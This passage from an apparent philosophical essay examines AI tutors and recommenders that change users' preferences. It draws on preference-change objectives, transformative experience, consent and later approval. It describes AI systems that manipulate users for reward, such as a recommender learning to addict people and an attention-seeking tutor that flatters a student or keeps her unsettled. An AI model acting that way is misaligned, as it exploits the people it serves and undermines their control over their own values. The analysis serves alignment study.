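The difficulty with long horizons is quite general. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified case in which a person has two possible conditions, the result of every action is certain, and the AI can change the person once and irreversibly. If the person's average score per step could be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, the change is optimal under the real-time objective whenever the horizon is long enough. This holds however strongly the person objects at first, because the initial objection counts only once while the gains keep accumulating.

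But some influence has immediate benefits and does harm later. Misleading headlines attract clicks at first but gradually lose readers' trust, so a system that optimizes only for the next step uses them, while one with a longer horizon has an incentive to stop. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon could also let a recommender learn how to make people addicted, which takes more time. A tutor that optimized only for Ana's rating of tonight's lesson would have a strong incentive to tell her that her essay was brilliant, though none to engineer a year-long crisis.

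It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. A recommender might choose one video at a time, based on how long it predicts the person will keep watching that session. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results, it ends up with the same policy as one that plans over the whole session, provided that its predictions are accurate and the environment is stable.

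### Asking every possible self

Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective in the table as a way of allowing good influence without first having to define it. A policy π passes the test if

$$E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \;\ge\; E_{\text{inaction}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad\text{for every } \theta \text{ the person could come to have}$$

Every self the person could become must expect to do at least as well with the AI's help as if the AI had done nothing. Each self compares only its own scores, so nobody has to decide how to convert one possible Ana's points into another's. The AI must choose a passing policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the rest.

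The rule can permit tutoring. Suppose a course in clear reasoning would be worth 20 points more than inaction to Ana the would-be partner, who would argue better in meetings, and 50 points more to Ana the teacher. If those are the only selves she could have, the AI may teach her, and the efficiency condition forbids it to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case in which Taylor can't choose between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every possible Taylor agrees that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career. But the rule doesn't determine which, and the paper breaks such ties arbitrarily. This gives the AI no reason to prefer one future Taylor, but it seems a strange way to settle someone's career.

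If the course also makes Ana slightly less likely to become a partner, so that Ana the would-be partner rates it one point below inaction, the AI may not teach it, even if Ana the teacher would rate it a thousand points above. In Bob's case, original Bob rates each showing of conspiracy theories 110 points below inaction, and he always has a veto, so the AI can't show him any.

The rule also gives a veto to selves that nobody wants to exist. Suppose Bob asks for lessons in checking sources. Converted Bob, the conspiracy theorist the AI could turn him into, would presumably hate them, and the rule counts his scores even if the AI never converts Bob. A more persuasive AI can turn people into a wider range of selves, so it needs agreement from more of them and has less freedom to help. We might welcome that as a restraint on a powerful system, but it could deny Bob the lessons he asked for.

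Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction may often be the only policy that passes the test, and suggest that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all. This advice is reasonable for a recommender that nobody needs, but less convincing for therapy, because a patient might, while depressed, prefer being left alone to being treated.

### What the person would want if better informed

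Bob's case seems clearer than Ana's partly because the conspiracy theories are presumably false. The model doesn't show this because θ combines beliefs with everything else that affects a person's scores. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If so, new information can change a preference without changing the values behind it, as when Ana learns that the partners are miserable. If she learns nothing new about law firms but stops caring about achievement, her values have changed.

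Carroll and colleagues likewise say that a change of belief alone shouldn't usually count as a change in someone's reward function. They mention that each step could be scored as the person would score it with correct beliefs. This would probably settle Bob's case. If he enjoys the material only because he thinks it reveals the truth, then a correctly informed Bob wouldn't give it +100, and the AI would have nothing to gain by converting him. It would also let the tutor tell Ana true things that change her plans.

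But the AI would have to work out what a better-informed Ana would want, and her behaviour may not be enough evidence. When a weak chess player keeps losing, a system that assumes people choose what they want will conclude that he is trying to lose. To avoid this mistake, it has to know that he is bad at chess, but his moves fit either explanation. Carroll and colleagues cite proofs that, in general, it is impossible to infer both what people want and where they go wrong from behaviour alone. The AI also can't consult the calm, impartial and fully informed judge that some philosophers have described. Roderick Firth, who developed the idea in 1952, thought such a judge would have to know everything.

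A deeper limit is that two well-informed versions of the same person can still disagree. Ana the lawyer and Ana the teacher could know the same facts about salaries, hours and unhappy partners, and have read the same philosophers, yet disagree about whether a life should aim at achievement. Unless some further fact would make them agree, there is no single set of informed preferences for the AI to serve. The order in which the AI taught her these things might even determine which Ana she became, as with the lessons that Armstrong's valet gave on charity. So informed preferences help most when an AI misleads someone, and least when it changes their values with true information.

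Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences change too much, and depend too much on context, to be the target for an AI with a broad role. They propose that AI systems meet standards suited to their social roles, such as being a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. A standard for tutors could forbid choosing readings in order to keep a student in crisis, whatever Ana prefers in January or June. This would distinguish her two tutors by how they taught, which Bob can't do with his numbers. But people who disagree about whether a tutor should unsettle a student's ambitions will also disagree about what the standard should be.

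### Setting limits on how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on Carroll and colleagues' model. They consider the every-self rule too cautious and suspect that it would usually recommend inaction. Their claim that inaction always satisfies the rule is slightly too strong, because inaction is worse than either career for every possible Taylor and so fails the efficiency condition. They start from the premise that AI will influence preferences whatever we do, and argue that designers should therefore govern how it does so.

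They divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and a person's sense of identity to abstract values, and they model beliefs separately. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five limits:

- **Coherence:** it must not cause too much conflict between the layers, for instance by feeding short-term wants that undermine a person's values.
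- **Endorsement:** the person must not regret the whole course of events too much, judging by the preferences they end up with.
- **Bounded influence:** it must not move their preferences too far or too fast from a baseline.
- **Accuracy:** it must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape their preferences.
- **Options:** the less certain it is about what they want, the more it should keep their options open.

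Kanwal and Tran offer this as an untested sketch for others to develop. It improves on scoring everything by final preferences because the person's later approval is only a condition to meet, so the AI gains nothing by making Ana ever more enthusiastic. But the AI can still meet the condition by changing her until she approves, and both of her tutors would satisfy it.

The accuracy limit would rule out a tutor lying about whether schools hire lawyers. It might not rule out one that chose only readings that were true but unsettling. The coherence limit could rule out the attention-seeking tutor, which keeps Ana's goals and values in conflict, but it could also rule out an honest philosophy course that did the same. Kanwal and Tran add up conflict over time, so a quick conversion could produce a lower total than months of careful doubt. An AI could also end the conflict by removing whichever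 value was causing it.

The limit on influence resembles Harms's penalty for changing someone's values, except that it sets a fixed allowance *B*:

$$\sum_t d\big(E_\pi[\theta_t],\,E_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)\le B$$

Here *d* is the distance between the preferences we expect at time *t* under the AI's policy π and those we expect under the baseline policy π₀. Suppose we rate Ana's devotion to achievement from 0 to 1. Without lessons it would stay at 0.9, and with them it falls to 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 over four months. The lessons then use up 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1 unit of the allowance. If the lessons stop and she stays at 0.5 for another four months, those months use up 1.6 more units. A lasting change therefore uses up more of the allowance than a temporary one, and a tutor close to its limit would have a reason to persuade her to value achievement as much as she used to.

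Kanwal and Tran do allow for a different baseline. In education, they suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor instead of with no tutor. If a good human tutor would have changed Ana in the same way, the AI's lessons use up none of the allowance. This leaves more room for teaching than Harms's formula did, and it would still count against an AI tutor that changed her much more than a good teacher would. But an attention-seeking tutor that changed her in the same way and at the same speed as a good teacher would also use up none of the allowance.

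The result now depends mostly on the choice of baseline. Kanwal and Tran admit that how a person would have developed without the AI is the wrong baseline for someone already heading towards addiction or violence, and that alignment remains "underdetermined without further normative commitments". They leave the baseline, the size of the allowance and the tolerance for regret to whoever builds the system. Ana could set some of these herself before the lessons began, but her January preferences would then determine how far she may later depart from them.

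## Can a person agree in advance to become someone with different values?

If Ana set the limits herself, nobody else would have to decide how far an AI may change her. Her consent in January would also come from values that the tutor hadn't yet influenced, unlike her approval a year later. We rely on this kind of permission in medicine, where a surgeon's cut is an assault if the patient didn't agree to it.

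A patient has to understand roughly what she is agreeing to. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* that people can't have this understanding before some of life's biggest choices, because they can't know what the result will be like or what they will care about afterward. Her main example is having a child.

### Paul's argument

Paul starts from the standard account of rational choice, in which a person gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies it by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Transformative Experience* illustrates this with a $100 bet on a football team that has an even chance of winning. The bettor gains $105 if the team wins and loses $100 if it doesn't, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100 = $2.50, which is better than not betting. If she isn't told what the prize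 is, she still knows the odds but can't calculate what the bet is worth, because she can't assign a value to winning.

Paul thinks that transformative choices lack a number in the same way. Her reasoning, as Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, reconstructs it, runs roughly as follows:

1. Part of an outcome's value to a person depends on what it is like for her to live it.
2. To judge that part, she has to imagine living it.
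3. She can imagine it only if she has already had an experience of that kind.
4. Some choices lead to kinds of experience she has never had.
5. So she can't give those outcomes a value, and the calculation can't start.

Someone who has always lived in a black-and-white room can read everything about colour and still not know what seeing red is like. Paul accepts that she may know other things about her options, such as what they cost. But the experience she can't imagine might be so good or bad that it outweighs everything she knows.

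Even if she could preview the experience, she would face a second problem. The experience may change her core preferences, so she has to decide which preferences to judge it by. Carroll and colleagues compared eight answers to this second problem, and set the first problem aside by assuming that everyone's scores were known.

Some decision theorists deny that transformative choices pose a special problem. They think people choose by their current preferences and don't need to work out a value for each outcome first, so a transformative choice is just a very uncertain one. This may be enough to show that the choice can be rational, but it does less to show that the person has consented. A patient who signs a form without reading it might be choosing consistently, but she hasn't given informed consent.

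### What kind of change is Ana agreeing to?

An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what something is like and she couldn't have learned this any other way. It is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences or values. Paul is interested in experiences that do both, but an experience can do one without the other. Most people who taste Vegemite for the first time learn something they couldn't have learned from a description, but their values stay the same.

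A choice that would change someone's values can be hard even if they can imagine what each option would be like. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2017) describes Aneri, who is deciding between police training and a job as a conservation officer. She values conformity a little more than self-direction, and would find police work frustrating with her present values. But she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and that police work would probably lead her to value conformity more. The police job would then suit her new values slightly better than the conservation job suits her present ones.

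Ana's philosophy lessons are more like Aneri's job than like seeing red. An evening of reading and argument is familiar to her, but it could change what she cares about. *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy* (Akhlaghi, 2022) lists university courses and moving literature among the things that change people's values. Ana may find it hard to imagine not wanting a partnership, but she has presumably stopped wanting other things since she was a child, so losing a desire wouldn't be wholly new to her.

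Therapy could involve both kinds of change. If Ana has panicked before every deadline since school, she may not know what it is like to work without panic, although a calm week on holiday would give her some idea. But she can imagine almost every step of a habit programme, such as leaving her phone in a drawer after nine. If the programme changes her values, it does so as these steps add up.

The memory implant is closest to Paul's own cases. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, describes Mike May, who had broken downhill skiing records as a blind man before an operation partly restored his sight after 43 years. After the operation, he had difficulty recognising cans of Coke in a shop and talking to someone while looking at them. A brochure could have listed those difficulties, but he probably could not have imagined living with them.

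So with most of the help people now ask AI for, the change in values is a more serious problem than the difficulty of imagining the result. That limits how much Ana can gain from learning what her new life would be like.

### Asking people who have been through it

Ana could ask former students. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, defends relying on this kind of advice and rejects Paul's claims about parenthood. Harman, who has a sister seven years younger and had watched a close friend raise a baby, says that loving her own child felt much as she had imagined. She couldn't know beforehand whether her baby would sleep well, but she could know what each possibility would be like. Not knowing which one will happen is ordinary uncertainty.

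She also argues that people can know an experience's value without being able to imagine it. If many people had opened a mysterious box and each reported an amazing experience unlike anything they expected, it would be reasonable to open it too, provided none seemed deluded and all seemed to be living more fulfilling lives. It would be equally reasonable to leave the box shut if everyone who opened it had become less happy.

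Paul's reply is that a choice made on other people's word isn't authentic, because the person hasn't assigned the value herself. This may be too much to ask of consent. Patients agree to operations they can't imagine, and we don't usually think that their surgeons wrong them. There is also some evidence that novelty matters less than Paul supposes. According to Villiger, Mathony and Messerli found in a 2022 meta-analysis that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. (That may not be very well, and predicting a feeling is different from predicting a value.)

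A more serious problem is that Ana would be asking people whom the lessons had already changed. Harman discusses a version of this problem. A parent can reasonably be glad that her child exists even if her life would have gone better without him, so her gladness is a poor guide for someone still deciding whether to have a child. Harman suggests asking for the reasons behind the judgement. Former students could tell Ana what became better and worse in their lives, and she could decide how much those things matter to her. She should also ask people who turned the lessons down or quit halfway.

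In 2018, the philosopher Sarah Moss pointed out a further difficulty with relying on statistics. Suppose 80% of students are glad they took the course, but only 30% of those who started with a strong ambition are. If Ana can't tell whether her ambition counts as strong, she doesn't know that she has an 80% chance of being glad. An AI tutor that adapts its lessons to each student makes this worse, because the other students took a partly different course.

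### Giving each self a share of the decision

Even someone who knows exactly how a change will turn out must still decide whose values to judge it by. Pettigrew proposes that a person should think of herself as a group of her past, present and future selves. The current self can decide for the group for a while, then passes that power to the next self. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a blog post about his book, he explains that he wrote the book after spending a long time trying to decide whether to adopt a child.

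To value an outcome, we take a weighted average of how the different selves would value it:

$$U = \alpha_1 U_1 + \alpha_2 U_2 + \dots + \alpha_n U_n, \qquad \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \dots + \alpha_n = 1$$

Here *U*₁ is the utility that the first self assigns to the outcome, and α₁ (alpha) is her share of the decision. If the outcome is uncertain, we multiply by probabilities in the usual way.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the lessons would certainly turn Ana into a teacher, and that she would stay a contented lawyer without them. Her selves rate the two lives like this:

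| | Ana at school | Ana in January | Ana in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons, stays a lawyer | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Lessons, becomes a teacher | 2 | 2 | 10 |

If the three selves get weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the lessons score 0.2 + 1 + 4 = 5.2, and she should refuse them. With weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, they score 0.2 + 0.6 + 6 = 6.8, and she should accept. In general, she should accept the lessons if her future self gets more than half the weight.

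Pettigrew doesn't say what the weights should be. He thinks Ana owes her future selves some weight because her decision affects them. She also owes something to past selves who made sacrifices for her, such as the girl who gave up her weekends to get into law school. But he acknowledges that these duties allow a wide range of weights, and in this example weights within that range can support either answer.

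As with Bob's scores, it isn't clear that we can add one self's points to another's. Like a temperature scale, a utility scale can be stretched or shifted without changing what it represents. If we halve all the scores of the Ana who became a teacher, her preferences are the same, but her 10 becomes a 5 and the lessons lose, whatever weight we give each self. Pettigrew therefore needs a way to match one self's scale to another's. He has proposed one, but philosophers disagree about whether any such method works. Pettigrew also shows that adding detail to the outcomes, such as whether an adopted child turns out to be introverted, can reverse the recommendation. He suggests describing outcomes in enough detail that any more would make no difference to how much the person values them.

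Paul objects that the method treats Ana's future self as somebody else, when the difficulty is that Ana has to live that life herself. Like the real-time and final objectives, the method also favours a tutor that makes the future teacher more enthusiastic. If the future teacher rated her life at 20, giving her rating less than a quarter of the weight would be enough to justify the lessons.

### Choosing to find out, or choosing to commit

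Ana can't know what it would be like to have different values, but she does know whether she wants to find out, and Paul's own solution is to base the choice on that. In a passage quoted in *Choosing to be changed*, a philosophical reply to the book, Paul says of having a child that "you choose it in order to discover who you'll become". Ana can rationally accept the lessons if she prefers discovery to staying as she is, and refuse them if she doesn't.

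Few philosophers have accepted this. Villiger reports that critics ask why an unknown experience could outweigh every other consideration except the value of discovery. Discovery also doesn't help someone choose between two transformative options, since both would reveal something. And if parents had a child mainly to find out who they would become, their reasons would seem to leave out the child. *Choosing to be changed* adds that people can often rely on commitments they already have. For example, a doctor called Julia may have no idea what volunteering in a Syrian hospital would be like, but if she values being a doctor and helping people in need, she has good reason to go.

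Commitments of this kind would count against Ana's lessons if her strongest commitment in January is to her career. Discovering who she would become would count in favour of the lessons, but it would support both tutors equally, because a year with the attention-seeking tutor would also reveal this.

Chang doubts that the kind of experiences Paul describes threaten rational choice, and is more interested in how making a choice can itself change a person. A plastic surgeon who gives up her wealthy life in Hollywood to work in a war zone may become a different person by deciding to go, before she leaves. In Chang's view, the surgeon creates a new reason to go by committing herself to going.

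Chang holds that people can create reasons by choosing, but only when their other reasons don't settle what they should do. Without that limit, someone could give himself a reason to jump off a cliff by deciding to jump. Critics doubt that people can create reasons at will even within the limit.

Chang's view might fit the evening when Ana writes her resignation letter. If by then she has good reasons to stay and good reasons to go, and neither set defeats the other, she could commit herself to teaching, and she, rather than the tutor, would have made the change. The view fits her consent in January less well, because her reasons then clearly favoured the partnership and she had no tie to break. Her reasons became evenly balanced during the lessons, and she would want to know whether she or the tutor had brought that about.

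### Working towards a value she only half understands

Agnes Callard's 2018 account of aspiration better describes why someone might ask for philosophy lessons. An aspiring wine connoisseur doesn't yet appreciate good wine, so she can't be drinking it for the pleasures connoisseurs get from it. But she suspects there is something to appreciate and wants to become someone who can. Callard calls reasons like hers proleptic, meaning they are provisional and aim at a good the person grasps only vaguely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that such reasons let her start rationally even though she doesn't know what the end will be like.

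Callard applies this to parenthood too. Becoming a parent is usually a long process rather than a single leap. People think about children, read about them and talk to parents. They make the decision somewhere in the middle, when they have already begun to change.

If Ana changed this way, she did much of the work herself. She may have felt in January that there was more to life than billing hours, asked for the lessons for that reason, and gradually understood what she had been looking for. Her consent was then more than permission to be changed, because she was already trying to change herself in that direction.

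However, she may have had no such feeling. If she took up philosophy only to argue better in meetings, and the lessons led her to leave the law, her original reasons don't cover that result. A vague aim is also easy for someone else to fill in. A beginner who can't yet tell good wine from bad will learn to like whatever her teacher praises, including wines the teacher is paid to sell. Ana would need other sources, such as a second teacher or other students, to find out whether she was moving toward her own aim or one the tutor had supplied.

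### Changes that nobody decides on

Edna Ullmann-Margalit wrote about such choices well before Paul. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compares decision theory, which suits medium-sized decisions, to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for atoms or galaxies. A big decision can't be undone, and it changes the beliefs and desires that make a person who they are, so they have no fixed standard for choosing.

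Ullmann-Margalit advises people to act reasonably rather than toss a coin. She suggests making the change more gradual and keeping the option to go back. A couple might live together before they marry. Ana might take lessons for a month, or spend a week of her leave helping in a school, before she makes any promises.

Small steps let Ana learn what each stage is like before she agrees to the next, which reduces Paul's first problem. But they can also add up to a large change that she never chose. Ullmann-Margalit's earlier paper *Opting* contrasts big decisions with two other ways of becoming a different person: conversion, and drifting, in which life carries someone along. People often drift into love. Having coffee with an acquaintance, and then dinner, doesn't transform a person's life, but decades later she may be unable to imagine who she would have been otherwise.

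A person can consent to each step of a change without consenting to the whole. Say we rate Ana's devotion to achievement at 0.9 in January, and she would refuse any programme that she expected to take it below 0.7. Each week, the coach suggests something that lowers it by 0.01, and she agrees because the change is tiny compared with her current level. After 40 weeks, she is at 0.5. She crossed her original limit in the twenty-first week, but that week's suggestion was not unusual, and by then her limit may have changed.

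Being free to stop at any time doesn't fully solve this. It protects her from a change she dislikes while it is happening, but it leaves the decision with whoever she has become by then. It also gives her no way to compare herself with who she was in January. She could write down at the start what she cares about and what would worry her, and have the coach show her the page every two months. She might laugh at it in June, but she would at least know that she had changed and could ask why. It would help if someone other than the coach chose the questions she answers at the start.

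### What the tutor could tell Ana beforehand

A patient can give informed consent without foreseeing everything. In 2020, Smith and Sisti proposed an enhanced form of consent for treatments that can change people's values. Doctors would tell patients that their values might change, so that patients could consider whether they want them to stay the same.

For a course of AI lessons, the tutor's provider could tell Ana a good deal:

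- how the tutor chooses readings, and what its training rewarded it for;
- how often students with ambitions like hers changed careers or dropped out, and what they said had become better or worse;
- how she can pause or leave, and which changes stopping won't reverse.

Some of this would surprise her only because she hadn't thought of it. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly observes that most people have never considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. Ana may never have considered that she would have little left to talk about with her colleagues at lunch, though she could easily imagine it once someone mentioned it.

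No provider could tell her what holding the new values will be like for her, or exactly which values she will end up with. Even if it withheld nothing, it couldn't tell her how much weight to give the judgement of the person she will become.

Providers also couldn't currently give her much of the second item on the list truthfully, because nobody has collected the data. They may be wrong about their own systems too. A company that had told its chatbot to recommend nothing, as Rahman and colleagues did, could have assured users in good faith that the chatbot wouldn't influence their priorities, and been wrong.

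Still, we can distinguish Ana's two tutors by what they disclosed, which we couldn't do using the measures of power or the choice of preferences. The attention-seeking tutor didn't tell her what its training rewarded or why it chose its readings, and she didn't get the philosophy lessons she had agreed to. We can draw this distinction without deciding whether teaching is a better life for her, and it would hold even if both tutors changed her values by the same amount.

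Suppose the tutor states plainly in its terms of service that it will try to keep Ana unsettled because unsettled people study more, and she accepts. She has consented, but she may be handing over the judgement she would need to notice that she should stop. *Informed consent, autonomy, false beliefs and ignorance* (2025) argues that concern for people's consent, not for their autonomy, justifies giving them information about medical procedures. If that is right, full disclosure could make Ana's consent valid without showing that the lessons would leave her in charge of herself.

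### Binding her later self

Ana could try to protect herself by making some of her January decisions irreversible. In one of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando can sign an agreement he can't cancel, which will send 10% of his pension to effective charities after he retires. He wants to do this now, but he knows that by then he will want to give the money to his children.

Derek Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will corrupt him. He tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. If we take him literally, the older man has no right to release himself from the promise, because somebody else made it. But then it is hard to see why the promise should bind him, since one person can't normally sign away another's freedom. The same difficulty arises when someone with dementia wants something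 that her earlier instructions forbid, because the more she has changed, the more those instructions resemble a stranger's.

On a milder reading, the Russian will be the same man with a different practical identity, meaning the commitments and goals he lives by. The philosopher Rebecca Chan draws this distinction. The older man would then still have some responsibility for the younger man's promises, but he could reasonably say that he had learned something since he was twenty.

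If Ana told her tutor in January never to help her leave the law, whatever she said later, the tutor would have to refuse if she asked for that help in June. It would be following an instruction she no longer agreed with and resisting correction from its own principal, which corrigibility is supposed to prevent. The instruction would also be a form of lock-in, even though Ana chose it herself.

Ana could ask for less, such as a waiting period. The tutor would wait two weeks before helping her with a resignation letter, which would protect her from resigning on a bad night but leave the final decision with her. She could also restrict the tutor's methods without restricting her own future, by forbidding it to flatter her or to pick readings because they would upset her. She would probably be glad of that restriction whether she ended up a lawyer or a teacher, so it doesn't require one of those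 future selves to control the other. If she came to enjoy the turmoil, she might want to lift the restriction, so it would be more useful if she could lift it only after a month away from the tutor than if she could lift it the same evening.

### Pressing someone to change, or to stay the same

Other people have views about Ana's career too. Akhlaghi asks when anyone may interfere with someone else's transformative choice, and one of his examples closely resembles Ana's case. Siavash is thinking of leaving a highly paid job in the city to become a schoolteacher, and his best friend Shireen wonders whether she should try to stop him.

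Akhlaghi argues that we can't justify interfering with a banker's choice to become a teacher by appealing to his best interests. We can't know whether teaching would suit him until he has tried it, and his interests as a teacher may differ from his interests as a banker. Appealing to expected utility has the same two problems. Akhlaghi instead proposes a right to *revelatory autonomy*, the right to decide for oneself to discover who one will become. This right comes from the value of making oneself, and other people have a duty not to interfere with it unless something more important is at stake. For example, we may stop someone from going on a killing spree to find out how it would change him. The right is stronger the more a choice is likely to change a person's values, so it protects going to university much more than eating a first cheeseburger.

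Akhlaghi thinks that even good arguments can violate this right. Shireen could respect Siavash's ability to reason and still press her case too early or too forcefully for him to think it through. She could also talk as if she knew better than he does what teaching would be like for him. According to a summary by Christ's College, Cambridge, where Akhlaghi works, giving factual information to someone who has asked for it can be permissible. So Ana's tutor may give her the figures on career changes if she asks for them, but it would wrong her by announcing in the middle of a lesson on Aristotle that people like her are much happier in schools.

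*Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?* (2025) challenges every part of this account and argues that it handles what we can't know beforehand no better than its rivals do. That could be true, because if the strength of the right depends on how much a choice will change someone, Shireen has to estimate that change before she can tell whether anything outweighs the right. Akhlaghi could answer that she needs only a rough estimate, but rival accounts could also use rough estimates of Siavash's interests.

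Silver (2026), in *Don't Tell Me to Change*, accepts Akhlaghi's right and adds its opposite, a right not to be transformed. His example is Samuel, a 17-year-old with enough credits to skip his last year of school. Silver thinks Samuel's parents would wrong him by forcing him to start university early, even if it would make him happier, because he is entitled to affirm the person he has made himself so far. This right doesn't depend on his current life being especially good, but people can forfeit it, as a bully may if his way of living violates other people's rights. High enough stakes can also override it, and Silver thinks someone who gives it up may still be wronged.

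Silver's right would forbid an AI to steer a contented lawyer into teaching because it predicted that she would thrive there. If she had asked for lessons in teaching, Akhlaghi's right would forbid the AI to weaken them to keep her in law. Together, the two rights cover both halves of Ammann's claim about legitimate value change. Under both, the AI's action is wrong because it interferes with the person's own part in shaping who she becomes.

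But both are rights to make a choice, and Ana may never face one during her lessons. If the tutor notices in April that her ambition is fading, it could stop and ask whether she wants to continue, but a question phrased as a warning would press her to stay as she is. If the tutor says nothing, the lessons will keep changing her without her having chosen that. To avoid both problems, the tutor would have to tell her what it had noticed in words that didn't favour either answer, which it may not be able to do.

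## Does approval after the change show that the change was right?

If Ana never faced a choice during the lessons, we can still ask her about them now. She says she is glad she took them. Her approval might give the tutor permission after the fact, much as agreeing beforehand would have done. Or it might give no permission but still be evidence that the change was good for her. Philosophers have defended both ideas, mostly when writing about parents and governments, who also change people and hope to be thanked later.

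### Permission after the fact

Subsequent consent comes after an intervention and supposedly justifies it. Gerald Dworkin suggested the idea in a 1972 article on paternalism, the practice of interfering with people for their own good. He described parents' restrictions as a bet that the child will eventually see the wisdom in them, and emphasised "what the child will come to welcome" over what the child welcomes now. He meant this to limit parents, since it counts against any restriction they don't expect the child ever to accept.

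In 1977 Rosemary Carter turned the suggestion into a set of conditions, which *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer, 1979) quotes. A person can consent explicitly, before or after the interference. Being disposed to consent afterwards is also enough, meaning that she would consent if someone asked her or gave her relevant information. On these conditions, Ana could count as consenting to her lessons even if nobody ever asks her about them.

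But an intervention can itself cause people to approve of it. John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist whose treatment replaces one of a patient's philosophical beliefs with another and leaves her pleased with both the new belief and the treatment. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) extends the example by questioning the psychiatrist. The psychiatrist says he may treat her because she will be glad he did. Asked why she will be glad, he can only answer that it is because he will have treated her.

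The defenders all try to exclude cases like this. The parents in Dworkin's account are betting that the child will *recognise* that they were right, which is possible only if they were. But then approval counts only if the restriction was wise anyway, and we can't tell recognition from indoctrination by listening to the child. One of Carter's further conditions bears on brainwashing. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, gives a fuller answer, arguing that ordinary prior consent shares the faults critics find in subsequent consent. People may see a change too favourably in hindsight, but they may also do so in advance. A scientist could brainwash someone into approving of yesterday's operation, but he could equally brainwash her into agreeing to tomorrow's. We would then dismiss her agreement as worthless but go on trusting prior consent in general.

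If someone had an opinion before being brainwashed, Chwang gives it more weight than their later approval. A child whose parents raise her in a cult has no earlier opinion, so he looks at how her approval came about and discounts it if the cause bypassed her rational processes. He leaves open exactly which causes do this.

The parallel with prior consent is weaker than it looks, because an intervention that changes someone's values can corrupt her later consent just by working. To corrupt her prior consent, the scientist would have to do something besides the operation, since an operation can't cause an agreement that came before it. It is also unclear whether Chwang's exclusion covers the attention-seeking tutor. Ana read everything the tutor gave her and thought hard about it, so her approval came through her own reasoning, even though the tutor had chosen what she would reason about.

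Chwang more usefully separates consent from gladness. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into the bag. You can be glad he did it and still make him pay for the bag. For Chwang, consenting to something means not minding it, so you give up any claim to compensation. Ana's gladness therefore doesn't show that she has consented, even afterwards. She may love teaching and still want her subscription fees back once she finds out how the tutor chose her readings.

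Chwang also considers a man who has sex with people who refuse him, because he justifiably believes that they will change their minds afterwards. Chwang is willing to grant that this is wrong, and explains that in sexual matters a refusal may outweigh consent given at another time. If that is because sex is so intimate, a refusal should probably carry the same weight when someone deliberately changes another person's values.

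### Glad, but with no reason to do it

Even if later approval can't grant permission, people often treat it as evidence that the change was right. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) described choosing one evening between working on an article and going to the cinema. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. This seems to be good reasoning.

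Suppose a 14-year-old is thinking about having a baby. If she has one, she will love him and be glad she had him. She may admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, but she won't wish she had, because then she would have had a different child. The same reasoning as before would imply that she should have a baby now, which hardly anybody believes.

Harman sets aside cases in which the gladness is a mistake, as when someone takes a drug that makes her choose terribly and feel happy with her choices. The young mother, by contrast, knows the facts, and it is reasonable for her to be glad, but her future gladness still gives her no reason to conceive at 14.

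If you know that you will reasonably believe something tomorrow, when you have more evidence, you may be able to treat your future self as an expert and believe it today, because beliefs are meant to be true and the truth stays the same. A similar principle for preferences might seem to support both arguments. It says that if you expect to have a reasonable preference in future, and won't be in a worse position to judge by then, you should have that preference now. But Harman argues that reasonable preferences can change without any new information, because we come to love new people and our characters change. The mother's preference depends on her love for a particular child, and at 14 she doesn't love him yet.

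One of Harman's cases is closer to Ana's. A woman is considering joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She doesn't mind being lazy, and she likes challenging authority. She knows that the army would make her tough and respectful, and that she would then value those traits. Harman denies that the woman's future gladness is a good reason to join, but admits that the mistake of treating it as one is harder to see here than in the case of the 14-year-old.

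The 14-year-old can choose wrongly, even though we often say that someone who would be glad of either choice can't go wrong. Comparing how glad each choice would make a person doesn't help either. Harman imagines a woman who is just managing to balance a career and four children. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but she would love him so much that she would be far gladder of having him than of having prudently stopped at four. An AI that aimed for the strongest possible approval would encourage her to have the fifth child.

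Harman concludes that future gladness is usually a good reason to think a choice is right, but that other facts can defeat that reason. The evening's work would make her glad because it really was better for her. Gladness is a poor guide if it would be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence. The same is true if it would come from loving someone, or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. Ana is probably fond of her pupils by now and can hardly imagine herself as a partner. So her gladness is weak evidence, even if the fair tutor taught her and the change was good.

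### Asking the people she might have become

Harman asks what people should choose for themselves, while Howard asks how we may treat someone else, which is closer to an AI tutor's situation. Howard is also more suspicious of gladness as evidence that a choice was right. Suppose you can spend the evening on an article or with an old friend. Neither will transform you, and you will be glad of whichever you choose, so your gladness doesn't show that you chose the better one. To learn anything from your gladness, you would have to know how you would have felt about the alternative.

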